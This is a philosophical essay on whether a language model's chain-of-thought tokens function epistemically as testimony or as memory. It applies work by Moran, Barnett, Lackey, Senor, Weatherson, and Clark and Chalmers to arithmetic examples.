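Neither the transmission account nor the statement view gives much weight to the fact that testimony usually involves one person addressing another. Richard Moran makes this fact central in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). A muddy footprint is evidence that somebody crossed the garden, whatever its owner intended. In his view, a speaker who tells you that she crossed the garden gives you a different kind of reason to believe it, because she openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. So for Moran, believing the speaker is basic, and believing the statement follows from it.

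Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, separates telling someone something from merely asserting it in front of him. Suppose a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. If he doesn't take this as any reason at all to believe it, he slights her. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, he could ignore it without slighting anyone. He can also doubt her without slighting her if he has seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because then he distrusts the watch. Hinchman explains this by treating telling as an invitation to trust. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a right to believe what she says just by recognising that intention. If somebody then challenges his belief, he is entitled to ask her for a reason.

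Philosophers call such views assurance accounts, and their defenders often compare assuring with promising. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, thinks the comparison gives them little support. If I promise Elmer and Alma that I will weed the garden, and Elmer accepts but Alma shrugs, Alma can't complain if I don't do it. An assurance doesn't depend on acceptance in this way. Once I assure you that it rained in Portland, I have vouched for it, and if that gives you a reason to believe it, you have that reason whether or not you accept my assurance.

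Moran also concedes that an assurance gives a good reason for belief only if the speaker is sincere and has been careful about the facts. Schmitt points out that on rival views, a plain assertion made under these conditions already gives a good reason. He grants that an assurance can give someone a practical reason to trust the speaker, but he denies that it gives any extra reason to think that what she said is true. This seems right for arithmetic. If a confident friend who is bad at multiplication takes responsibility for the answer 292, that gives me no extra reason to believe it.

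### Whether a pass can tell anyone anything

On an assurance account, the model's line is testimony only if something vouched for it or invited trust in it. A single pass is a poor candidate because the equation takes several tokens, so no one pass states it. The speaker would have to be the model, or the whole system that includes the program that picks the tokens. The literature on machine assertion is about such systems, so applying it to single passes requires an inference.

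Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a speaker makes assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents who deal with it can sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that such a model still can't be sanctioned in the relevant sense. Intermediate lines may have trouble with both requirements. If developers reward only right final answers, a line's function may just be to help the model reach one, and an earlier pass is over before any later pass could sanction it.

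The model as a whole can do part of what Hinchman asks of a teller. If a user challenges 282, the model may well write that 40 × 6 is 240 and 7 × 6 is 42, which add up to 282. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to the norms of language in this way from owning a claim as a commitment to answer for, which models do not do. Hinchman's test of slighting suggests that reasoning text isn't telling anyway, since a model that writes "47 × 6 = 282" and then checks the product slights nobody. The same is true of a person who checks her own sums, so this supports the comparison with memory, if it supports anything. But Hinchman allows that a speaker might be telling something only to herself.

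*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) proposes a less demanding notion of assertion, called quasi-testimony. A machine's words qualify if its makers designed it to produce them in a way that feels enough like testimony to the hearer, and if the words conform to a norm modelled on the norms for human testimony. An automated gate announcement at an airport is a clear example, since passengers rely on it just as they would on a member of staff. Freiman and Miller wrote about machines with scripted messages, but their definition also works fairly well for a user who reads the model's line. It works less well for a later pass of the model that reads the same line, because the definition depends on how the output feels to the hearer, and nobody knows whether a later pass feels anything when it reads a token.

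Some philosophers go further and say that only a machine capable of insincerity can assert. Freiman and Miller think this is too strict, because it would exclude the gate announcement. They also point out that machines can already mislead by design, as when designers have a call centre's recording tell callers that they are third in line because they expect this to keep them waiting. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations on both sides and places chatbots in an intermediate category, "proto-assertors".

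Lackey thinks that only persons testify, because persons have intentions, desires and goals. Freiman and Miller report an objection from Billy Wheeler, who asks why a speaker must be a person if she need not even believe what she says. Lackey could answer that Stella at least intends to inform her class, but she would have to qualify this answer, because she also thinks that an eavesdropper can learn from a speaker who doesn't intend to inform him.

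Sanford Goldberg objects that relying on a person differs from relying on an instrument. When you rely on a thermometer, your belief is only as good as your own grounds for relying on it, such as its record or what you know about the manufacturer. When you rely on a person, her care or carelessness can also affect how well supported your belief is. If the earlier pass is like the thermometer, all the support for using 282 would have to come from the later pass's own grounds for relying on it. Freiman and Miller answer that people, too, often just pass on information. In their example, a policeman on patrol sends to ask how his wife is, and the answer "She's fine" comes back through a neighbour, a woman hanging out laundry and a paperboy. Each of them is responsible only for repeating the message accurately, and the paperboy can say so if the policeman doubts him.

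### The program draws 292

Suppose the pass that produces the product gives 282 a probability of 0.55, 292 a probability of 0.30, and three other numbers 0.05 each. The program draws 292, so the total comes out as 4052.

No one can know that 47 × 6 is 292, because the product is 282. But the transmission account would face a further difficulty even if the program had drawn 282. The pass finished before the draw, so whatever it held was the same in both cases. If that was enough to count as knowing that the product is 282, then the pass also knew this when the program wrote 292, and the text contradicted its source. Stella made a true statement despite a false belief, whereas here the statement was false even though the nearest thing to a belief favoured the truth. But if a probability of 0.55 is too low for knowledge, as it surely is for a person, then the pass had no knowledge to transmit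 in either case, and a later pass that read "282" would be relying on a lucky draw.

Suppose a colleague thinks the product is probably 282 but may well be 292, throws dice to choose between them, and announces the result as if she had worked it out. On the transmission account you learn nothing from her, and on Hinchman's account she has abused your trust. The model's line also gives no sign that it was chosen at random, but in that case nobody is to blame.

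Some sign of the earlier pass's uncertainty may still reach the later pass through the activations. This channel is more like memory than testimony, because a hearer has no such access to a speaker's state of mind. The transmission account concerns what a speaker conveys by saying something, and the text contains only the number.

The statement view copes better because it requires only that lines like this one be a reliable guide to the truth. That depends partly on the program that picks the tokens. Engineers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities as they are. At 0.5 it squares each one and rescales them so that they add up to 1, which for 282 gives

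0.55² / (0.55² + 0.30² + 3 × 0.05²) = 0.3025 / 0.4 ≈ 0.76

If the pass gives probabilities like these for a hundred products, with the right answer always the most probable, about 55 of the written lines will be right at a temperature of 1 and about 76 at 0.5. All of them will be right if the program always takes the most probable token. The passes, and whatever they hold, are the same in all three cases. If the pass is the speaker, the transmission account has to treat the cases alike. On the statement view, a later pass has much better support for relying on the line when the program always takes the most probable token than when it samples at a temperature of 1.

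A defender of transmission can reply that the speaker is the whole system, including the program that makes the draw. The draw would then be when the system forms its belief. After drawing 292 it would believe 292, and after drawing 282 it would believe 282, but only by luck. These verdicts are sensible, but the system's belief now amounts to little more than what it wrote, and asking whether it knows becomes asking whether such lines are reliable. That leaves the two views little to disagree about. They already disagreed little about many lines. If the pass had given 282 a probability of 0.999, for example, both would favour relying on it.

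Applying the statement view to a model raises problems beyond Lackey's restriction to persons. It is unclear whether a later pass has the grounds for trust that she requires of hearers. The view also requires the statement to have content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. If they are right, the line states nothing, and "reliable" can only mean that later passes that use its digits tend to reach the right total. That may be enough for the weaker reading of the question.

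The harder problem is deciding which lines count as similar. Suppose a model is given 1,000 products like 47 × 6, and it gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 for 950 of them and 0.55 for the other 50. At a temperature of 1, about 977 of the lines will be right. If 47 × 6 is one of the 50, then "47 × 6 = 292" belongs both to the full set of lines, of which nearly 98% are right, and to a small group, of which about 55% are right. Lackey's view alone doesn't settle which figure matters. The digits look the same in either group, so a later pass could tell the groups apart only by using something besides the text.

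## A detective, a police chief and a diary

The line "47 × 6 = 292" is hard to assess on its own because it doesn't show how the model got the answer. Reasoning text often includes some working beside a result, though, which may show where a mistake came from. Barnett (2015), in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, bases a theory of memory and testimony on the difference between having a conclusion and having the reasons for it.

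He begins with a detective who examines some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later the detective tells the chief of police that it was Plum, without going over the clues again. His belief still rests on the clues, so whether he is justified depends on whether they point to Plum. The chief doesn't know the clues. He has only the detective's word and whatever he knows about the detective, so he may be justified even if the detective misread every clue. Years afterwards the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, and he reads in his old diary that Plum did it.

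He now seems to be in the chief's position, although he wrote the entry himself. But reading an old diary also seems a lot like remembering. If both comparisons hold, remembering is like taking someone's word, and Barnett notes that most philosophers who have written about both memory and testimony have accepted some version of that view. Barnett agrees that reading the diary is like being in the chief's position, but denies that it is like remembering.

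### Sherlock and Clouseau

Barnett defends what he calls the naive theory of testimony. When someone tells you something, you first learn that she said it. Whether you may then believe it depends on your own grounds for thinking that she is sincere and reliable. The theory is compatible with Hume's view that those grounds must come from experience, and with the view, closer to Reid's, that everyone is entitled to them from the start.

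Suppose Sherlock tells you that the butler left at nine, and Clouseau tells you that the safe was empty. Sherlock has good reasons for what he says and Clouseau doesn't, but nothing you know favours either man, and you believe both. Barnett thinks your two beliefs must be equally justified. Philosophers who think that a speaker's reasons can justify the hearer's belief have to disagree, because Clouseau has no good reasons to pass on. Barnett attributes this view to Owens and Schmitt, and more tentatively to Burge. (On Graham's reading Burge isn't committed to it, since Rick can be warranted in believing even a guess of Sally's.)

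Barnett's argument against them is easiest to follow if we treat a justified belief as one you ought to hold and an unjustified belief as one you ought not to hold. Here p is what Sherlock says and q is what Clouseau says. O stands for "you ought", B for believing, and W for withholding belief, which covers every attitude other than belief.

1. If O(not Bq), then O(Wq). Anyone who considers q without believing it is withholding belief from it.
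2. O(not both Bp and Wq). You have no reason to trust Sherlock more than Clouseau, so it would be irrational to believe only Sherlock.
3. Not both O(Bp) and O(Wq). Otherwise you would be obliged to do exactly what line 2 forbids.
4. Not both O(Bp) and O(not Bq). This follows from lines 1 and 3, and it contradicts the view that you should believe Sherlock but not Clouseau.

Many philosophers think that evidence permits beliefs but doesn't require them. To accommodate them, Barnett replaces line 1 with the Existence thesis, which states that whatever your evidence is, at least one attitude to any proposition is justified. So if you aren't justified in believing Clouseau, you must be justified in withholding belief from what he says. Existence allows that several attitudes may be justified at once, and that a drug might leave someone unable to take the justified one. It only rules out cases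 where no attitude is justified.

Someone might reply that two attitudes can each be permissible alone but not together. If the forecast is ambiguous, perhaps you may believe both that it will be cloudy and that it will rain, or withhold belief from both, but you may not expect rain while having no view about clouds. Barnett answers that this doesn't help with Sherlock and Clouseau, because on the view he is attacking, withholding belief is the only justified attitude to Clouseau's claim. Withholding belief from that claim therefore can't also be what makes it wrong to believe Sherlock.

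An externalist, who thinks that facts outside a person's mind can affect whether her beliefs are justified, can reply more directly that believing only Sherlock would be irrational but that this shows nothing about justification. Barnett points out that most externalists already make a concession to rationality, because they deny that a belief is justified when the person has strong reasons to doubt it. That concession doesn't help here, since you have no reason to doubt either man, yet their theory still implies that you should hold an irrational pair of attitudes. He adds that philosophers who think testimony passes on justification mostly argue from an analogy with memory, which doesn't produce this conflict between justification and rationality. A reliabilist, who thinks that a belief's justification depends on how reliably it was formed, doesn't need the analogy. She can still call your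 belief in Sherlock justified, as long as she accepts that this gives you no guidance about whom to believe.

### Conclusions from Monday and Tuesday

The diary model treats memory the way the naive theory treats testimony. When you seem to remember something, you first learn that you seem to remember it. You may then believe it if you have reason to think that your memory accurately records your past judgements and that those judgements are usually right. Barnett finds the model in Roderick Chisholm, Richard Feldman and John Pollock, and traces it back to Descartes.

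Pollock defends this model by pointing to long arguments. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so by the end of a long argument they are no longer thinking about its premises. He concludes that their reasons for the last step can include only what they are thinking at that moment and the fact that they seem to remember establishing the rest. On this model, evidence you could easily recall but aren't recalling justifies your belief no more than clues on an unread page of the diary.

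Barnett tests the diary model with two beliefs. On Monday you work out from a museum's timetable that it opens at ten. On Tuesday you conclude from a horoscope that your landlord will raise the rent. On Wednesday you recall both conclusions without thinking about how you reached them. You have forgotten nothing, reconsidered nothing and learned nothing relevant since. According to the diary model, the two beliefs are equally justified on Wednesday because your memory presents them in the same way. Barnett thinks the museum belief is justified and the rent belief isn't. You hold each for the same reasons as before, and the horoscope is still a poor reason.

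The argument about Sherlock and Clouseau doesn't undermine this verdict. You still know where each belief came from, so it would be sensible to keep the museum belief and drop the rent belief. There is therefore a justified attitude to the rent question, as Existence requires, and you can take it.

Most philosophers call the view Barnett defends here preservationism. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, uses the name only for the claim that a justified belief stays justified, at least provisionally, as long as memory retains it. Barnett also thinks that an unjustified belief stays unjustified, and the rent example depends on this second claim.

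### Two entries in an old diary

An obvious explanation of these verdicts is what Barnett calls the responsibility account, on which a belief is justified if the person is blameless for holding it. If Clouseau misleads you, he is to blame, but if you believed a horoscope, you are. The account gives the verdicts Barnett wants about the two witnesses and the two remembered beliefs, but it treats the detective's diary like memory, since the detective has only himself to blame for a bad entry.

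Barnett thinks that is the wrong place for it. Suppose that years ago you wrote two conclusions in your diary along with your reasons, which were good for one and bad for the other. You have since forgotten all of it. Today you read only the conclusions and believe both. On the responsibility account, the two beliefs may differ in justification. Then, by Existence, you could be justified in believing one entry and withholding belief from the other, although nothing you have read favours either. Barnett finds this as implausible as believing Sherlock and not Clouseau, so he gives both entries the same verdict.

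Barnett's own explanation is that a good answer to "Why do you believe that?" gives the considerations that convinced the person. The detective's thoughts about the clues helped cause the chief's belief, but they didn't convince the chief, who had never heard of them. The chief was convinced because the detective said so. Barnett adds that if reasons justify a belief at all, they are the reasons for which the person holds it.

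Memory normally keeps a belief together with its reasons, whereas the diary gives the detective a new belief with a new reason. You have believed for years that your oldest friend has a certain name, including the many hours when you weren't thinking about her. During those hours you didn't seem to remember her name, so a seeming memory can't have been your reason for the belief. Barnett thinks it unlikely that your reason changes every time she comes to mind. The detective, however, had no belief about the murderer just before opening the diary. He forms one on reading the entry, and his reason for it is that he wrote it down. Barnett accepts that this makes the distinction depend on where a person's mind ends, and that a notebook would count as memory if it were part of someone's mind.

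Longworth's *Preserving Reasons* (2021) disputes the testimony side of the contrast, defending a view on which a hearer can come to believe something for the speaker's own reasons. If that is possible, one could accept Barnett's link between reasons and justification and still say that the clues justify the chief's belief. Barnett can answer that the chief, if asked why he suspects Plum, would mention the detective, because he has nothing else to mention. That test seems too strict for people who have forgotten their reasons, but the chief never had the clues.

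### Doubts about the remembered beliefs

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, agrees that memory is unlike a diary but doubts that the Monday and Tuesday beliefs show it. The believer, whom he calls Kim, has forgotten nothing and so still has the evidence behind each belief. Weatherson holds that evidence screens off judgement, meaning that once you have the evidence, having once drawn a conclusion from it gives you no further support. A time-slice theorist, who counts only how things are now, can therefore agree that Kim's bad belief is unjustified, because the bad evidence is still all he has for it. The example is a problem only for someone like Pollock, who counts only what Kim is thinking at the moment.

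Weatherson also rejects Existence. He imagines Ned, who has foolishly decided to buy a wooden bed when his evidence shows that he would prefer a metal one. Ned is already driving to the shop. It would be irrational to buy the wooden bed, but Weatherson thinks it would also be irrational to reopen a settled question with no new evidence, so Ned has no rational option. If people's own mistakes can leave them with no rational option, a defender of the responsibility account could say that your old carelessness has left you with no justified attitude to the bad entry in the diary. That would weaken Barnett's argument about the two entries, but it wouldn't help with Clouseau, because you made no mistake there.

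Weatherson objects that the diary model leads to a regress, an argument he takes from Matthias Steup. To learn that your memory is reliable, you would need to know its track record, and you can't know that without remembering it. You can check a stranger's directions by walking to the station, but you can't check your memory without using it. When Weatherson remembers that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, he thinks his evidence is that they won, not that he seems to remember it.

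Memory is still open to doubt. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, a traveller to Shangri La knows that a coin toss will decide his route, and that if he comes by sea, the guardians will replace his memory of the journey with one of the mountains. He comes by the mountains and remembers them accurately, but he would remember them either way. Weatherson accepts that the traveller can no longer rely on his memory. The traveller loses his warrant because he has a positive reason for doubt, which is different from merely lacking proof that his memory works.

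### When the evidence is gone

Barnett deliberately chose easy cases, in which people still have their reasons even if they aren't thinking about them. For most remembered beliefs, people no longer have their reasons. For example, Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, believes that Abraham Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theater, but he no longer knows which teacher or book he learned it from. Alvin Goldman used forgotten evidence against internalism, the view that only a person's mental life affects her justification. If the evidence has left her mind and the belief is still justified, something else seems to be justifying it.

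In Gilbert Harman's example, as Weatherson tells it, Karen reaches a conclusion on good but misleading evidence, then forgets the evidence. Later she learns facts that discredit that evidence, but doesn't realise that they bear on her belief. Harman thinks she may reasonably keep the belief, because nobody can keep track of the evidence for all their beliefs. He concludes that people may trust their memories unless they have a special reason not to.

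On Barnett's account, a belief gets its justification from the reasons for which the person holds it, which leaves it unclear what justifies a belief whose reasons have been forgotten. He allows that the diary model may be partly right about such cases. If so, the detective's justification changes in kind when he forgets the last clue, even if his confidence about Plum stays the same.

Preservationists can say instead that the old justification continues, but Frise raises two difficulties. Brown learned something from a textbook called *United States History*, forgot where she had learned it, and now discovers that the book is mostly false. If her belief is still justified, it is justified even though its source has been discredited. If it isn't, she has lost her justification by learning something that, as far as she can tell, has nothing to do with the belief. Frise's other example is a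 man who comes into existence at noon as the exact mental twin of somebody with a long past. It seems odd to say that only one of them has justified beliefs, yet preservationism can't explain the new man's justification, because he has no past for it to come from.

### Nora forgets a doubt

People forget reasons for doubt as well as evidence. Lackey argues in *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005) that memory can therefore give a belief a standing it didn't have before. In one of her examples, as Senor retells it, friends have convinced Nora that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, a very reliable friend whom she knows to be an atheist, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. She is caught off guard and believes him. Years later she has forgotten her doubts about atheists but still has the belief. Lackey thinks Nora didn't know it at first, because of her doubts, but knows it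 now.

One of Senor's two replies is that a forgotten doubt can go on counting against a belief, just as forgotten evidence can go on supporting it. He says much the same about another of Lackey's examples, in which Arthur's aunt correctly tells him that the mayor takes bribes, while the news media, which he never follows, falsely deny it. Lackey thinks the denials, which Arthur should have known about, kept him from knowing the truth until the cover-up came out. Senor compares Arthur to a man who buys a $25,000 car and illegally avoids $2,500 in sales tax. If the government abolishes the tax two months later, the man is still to blame for not paying it.

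His other reply grants Lackey's verdict but denies that it supports her conclusion. He distinguishes prima facie justification, which is support that would be enough if nothing counted against it, from justification all things considered. If a parchment in a museum looks red to you, your eyesight gives you prima facie justification for believing that it is red, but a label wrongly stating that it is under a red light defeats that justification. On his account, Nora had prima facie justification from Calvin all along. Memory added no support, and forgetting only removed what had defeated her justification. Bernecker (2010), in *Précis of memory*, describes cases like this in much the same way but says that memory generates justification in them, so the dispute is partly about words.

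Senor's second reply seems right about where the support comes from, but it doesn't settle whether Nora should now believe what Calvin told her. If she shouldn't, then by Existence she would be justified in withholding belief, but she no longer has any reason to withhold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman and Matthew McGrath defend beliefs like hers on similar grounds. Lackey answered Senor in *Why memory really is a generative epistemic source* (2007). According to the encyclopedia, she holds that forgetting a doubt and forgetting evidence can have different effects.

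### When the working is still on the page

None of these philosophers discusses language models, so this comparison is an inference from their views. Suppose a model writes "40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 6 = 42, so 47 × 6 = 282", and a later pass adds 282 to 3760. That pass is more like a detective who rereads his entire diary before writing each new word than like the chief or someone who reads a single entry. Every pass takes in the whole text, so it receives the clues along with the conclusion.

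The pass takes in the whole text but may not use all of it. Attention may give the working so little weight that the total depends almost entirely on the digits 282. Barnett doesn't count reasons that a person could easily get but doesn't yet have, and by that standard such a pass would be close to someone who reads a single diary entry. Experimenters could test this by changing 42 to 52 in the working, leaving 282 alone, and seeing whether the model's next words change.

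Suppose the model makes that slip and writes "40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 6 = 52, so 47 × 6 = 292". If the text works as memory, preservationism implies that the step is still bad when a later pass reads it, so that pass has no warrant for using 292. Treating the text as testimony gives the same result. If the detective hands over his clues and they plainly don't point to Plum, the chief can't rely on the detective's reputation instead. By Weatherson's principle, the words "so 47 × 6 = 292" add no support beyond the two products before them.

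Checking the working can change how much a reader should trust an answer. Suppose a model does 1,000 such products and gets 950 right. The working contains a wrong intermediate product for 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. A reader who sees only the answers should give each a 0.95 probability of being right. A reader who checks the working should give an answer a probability of 10/50, or 0.2, if the working contains such an error, and 940/950, or about 0.99, if it doesn't.

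The memory and testimony answers give different results when a flaw in the text is visible but hard to spot. If the text is memory, the flaw spoils the later steps whether or not anything detects it, just as Tuesday's belief stayed unjustified while you weren't thinking about the horoscope. If it is testimony, a chief who looks at the clues and can't interpret them may still defer to a detective with a good record, because the detective knows more than he does. But a later pass is a run of the same network as the earlier one, so it can't defer to superior expertise. It may have more text to work with, but if the network is bad at noticing a flaw, it will probably miss it both times. In this respect the memory answer fits better.

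Requiring a model to recheck everything would be too demanding. In an argument of 100 steps, rechecking all the earlier steps before each new one would take 4,950 checks. Weatherson's point about settled questions suggests a more sensible policy of relying on earlier steps until there is a reason to doubt them. A visible slip like "7 × 6 = 52" is such a reason, but a model may not respond to it. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file experiment, the model followed supplied reasoning that didn't match its own history of events.

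A model can also give the right answer after incorrect working. Suppose it writes "7 × 6 = 52, so 47 × 6 = 282". Levy and colleagues warn that reasoning text may not show how a model reached its answer, so the network may have got 282 by a sound route that it never wrote down. On Barnett's account, support depends on the route that actually produced the answer, so 282 may be well supported. But the slip gives the later pass a reason to doubt 282, and in Senor's terms its support is prima facie and defeated. If someone then deleted the working and kept only "47 × 6 = 282", the text would no longer contain that reason for doubt, and the later pass would be in Nora's position. Lackey's view suggests that the later pass could now rely on the answer, while on Senor's first reply the deleted slip would still count against it.

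## A man who keeps his memory in a notebook

Barnett treats an old diary as testimony from one's former self, but he accepts that a notebook would count as memory if it were part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that some notebooks are part of their owners' minds.

Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears about the same exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his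 notebook.

Clark and Chalmers think it is needlessly complicated to say that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, just as it would be to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also describe Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto goes to 51st Street, so in their view the two men have different beliefs.

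The parity principle supports these verdicts. According to this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside. For example, players of the computer game Tetris often press a button to turn a falling shape and find out whether it will fit a gap. Turning the shape this way takes about 300 milliseconds, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000.

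### Four conditions for a notebook

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make Otto's notebook resemble memory:

- It is always at hand, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would help.
- He can get the information out of it easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and that is why it is there.

They are sure that the first three matter but have doubts about the last, because people may pick up beliefs without noticing or through memory tampering.

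Reasoning text meets the first condition better than a notebook does. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but a language model takes in all the text so far on every pass, up to a length limit beyond which software must drop or shorten some of it. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies the conditions to agents, systems in which a language model can use other software, such as a searchable store of notes. It treats constant and quick access as a property of the store. Whether the agent consults and trusts the store depends on how engineers set up the agent, or on whether the model searches the store.

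A model makes no such choice about its own reasoning text, but it may still not use the text. According to *The Library Theorem* (2026), a model with an indexed file system forms an extended cognitive system only if it consults the index instead of answering from what it learned in training. By the same standard, a model isn't using its earlier lines as memory if it learned in training that 47 × 86 is 4042 and writes this total whatever those lines contain.

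Easy access is harder to judge. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes chain of thought as a form of memory, but notes that a model must interpret a growing text with a fixed number of sequential operations. A later pass can easily use a line like "47 × 6 = 282", but other information takes more steps to extract. Suppose the text lists 40 lockers, each containing the number of the locker to open next. Every line is in view, but a pass that followed the trail one locker at a time could run out of layers before it reached the end. Earlier passes would have to write down some of the stops before a later pass could easily use the information. Clark and Chalmers would likewise be less willing to say that Inga's friend Lucy had a belief about the address if she could recall it only after a long struggle or with a psychotherapist's help.

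Models often seem to trust their earlier reasoning text automatically. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, the model followed reasoning that the experimenters had swapped in. But the trust isn't complete, because models also write things like "I need to reconsider this approach" and then change an answer.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because it is doubtful that anything in the model consciously endorses a line. A weaker version might require only that an earlier pass gave the number a high probability. In the earlier example, 282 would meet this condition with a probability of 0.55, but a randomly drawn 292 would not, and neither would a line that a user inserted into the reply. If we drop the condition, as Clark and Chalmers are inclined to, the inserted line counts as memory as much as any other. They ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had tampered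 with, and leave the question open.

### Whether the notebook is really memory

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa joke that on Clark's view a pencil can think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They say this view commits the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. Nerves are coupled to the muscles they control but are not part of them. Likewise, they argue, Otto's constant use of his notebook doesn't make it part of his mind.

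They say that whether the notebook is part of his mind depends on the kind of process that goes on in it. They propose that thinking must involve content that does not derive from convention. The words "53rd Street" get their meaning from how people use them, whereas a thought about the street does not get its meaning from any agreement. They claim only that, as a matter of fact, the evidence places such processes in the brain and nowhere else.

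Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda (2017) also defends the extended mind against them in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. A defender can say that nobody believes the pencil thinks by itself, and that a single neuron doesn't think either, though it is part of something that does.

We can learn little about language models from evidence about human brains, but the condition on content might still apply to them. In ordinary English, "282" has its meaning by convention. But if Levy and colleagues are right, the later pass depends on how the network decodes the digits, and nobody settled that by agreement. The network did learn from human writing, but Adams and Aizawa deny that such historical dependence makes content derived. In their example, nobody would picture overlapping circles as sets if people had not invented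 such diagrams, but it doesn't follow that the mental picture gets its meaning from the convention. They could still say that any underived content is in the activations, and that the tokens are marks that serve as a tool for producing it.

Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that a notebook like Otto's is not memory, though he does not dispute that minds can extend beyond the head. He first tests Clark and Chalmers's conditions on human memory and finds that it meets only the first. People store things they never believed, and at any moment they can't reach much of what they have stored. When something comes to mind, they judge whether to trust it, partly by how detailed it is and how easily it came. So if reasoning text fails the condition about automatic trust, Inga's memory fails it too.

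Human memory would meet looser conditions, but so would Otto's notebook. Michaelian thinks the two have different functions. People design notebooks to keep entries exactly as they were. Human memory builds representations that are useful now, partly for imagining what might happen next, and it alters what it stores. On his view, the notebook therefore resembles memory but isn't memory.

By that standard, reasoning text isn't memory either, because its characters don't fade or blend. What a model learned in training is closer to human memory in one respect. The model probably stores "7 × 6 = 42" across numbers that also store many other facts, much as some psychologists think the brain does. Unlike a person's memories, these numbers normally stay the same while the model is in use.

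Michaelian's conclusion is about what kind of thing memory is, and he distinguishes it from the claim that memory preserves justification. A notebook could be a different kind of thing from Inga's memory and still preserve the justification for an entry. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, suspects that the comparison goes wrong even earlier, when Clark and Chalmers picture Inga's memory as a kind of notebook. He suggests treating remembering as something a person does. On that approach, what the later pass does with the line "47 × 6 = 282" would matter more than what kind of thing the line is.

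### Ten seconds and one word

Otto forgets a lot, but he can still read, knows that he has a notebook and wants to see the exhibition. Levy and colleagues imagine someone in a much worse position, alone with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds her memory resets to what it was when she entered the room, and in each interval she can read the board and add one word. In an hour she can write 360 words. She may do several calculations in her head and write down only the result, and she may use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. Each interval stands for a forward pass, and each word for a token.

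Levy and colleagues conclude that people should treat reasoning tokens as state rather than as a narrative. In computing, state is whatever a process needs to carry forward to continue. For example, two players can resume a chess game from its current position, though many sequences of moves could have led to it. Suppose the woman in the room has to find the ninth Fibonacci number, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The board ends up reading 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. She needed the earlier numbers to reach 34, but nothing on the board shows how she added them, or whether she worked out two at a time. Levy and colleagues suspect that even a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" may only mark a point in the process.

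The two descriptions are compatible, since the board is also a correct list of Fibonacci numbers. The idea of state adds a similarity to Burge's preservative memory. The mathematician at step 90 uses "n is odd" without thinking about having proved it, and a process uses its state without treating it as a report about the past. A hearer, at least on Barnett's and Malmgren's accounts, starts from the fact that somebody said something. In this respect, tokens that work as state are more like memory than testimony. But calling a token state doesn't settle whether it is warranted, because 292 can be part of the state just as easily as 282.

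Levy and colleagues also object to calling the reasoning text a scratchpad. A person's scratchpad supplements her memory, whereas the tokens are all that passes from one step of the model to the next. The model's general knowledge is also available at every step, but it doesn't change, so it can't carry information about what happened earlier. A later step therefore depends on the text even more than Otto depends on his notebook. Adams and Aizawa would answer that dependence doesn't make something part of a mind, just as a diver's air tank isn't part of her lungs. It also counts against the comparison that Otto still exists when his notebook is closed, whereas between steps there is only the text and an idle network.

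The story overstates the loss of memory. In a web version, Levy and colleagues add that to match how most language models work, we should imagine the woman rereading the board from the beginning before each interval and trying to predict every word. In doing so she repeats the mental work that led to each word, which nobody can do just by reading an ordinary diary.

### Talking to oneself

People also use words to guide their thinking, without treating the words as a record. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner suggests that language models could do for larger AI systems what inner speech does for people. He draws on a disagreement between the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky about why small children talk to themselves. Piaget thought it was an immature form of conversation that children outgrow. Vygotsky thought it helps them solve problems, and that it gradually becomes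 a whisper and then silent inner speech.

A child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep her movements in order. She isn't using the rhyme as evidence of what she used to believe or taking anyone's word for the next step. The line "47 × 6 = 282" may prompt "total 4042" in a similar way. The question of warrant remains, though. It still matters whether the prompt is a good one, because a rhyme with a missing verse will leave the shoe untied.

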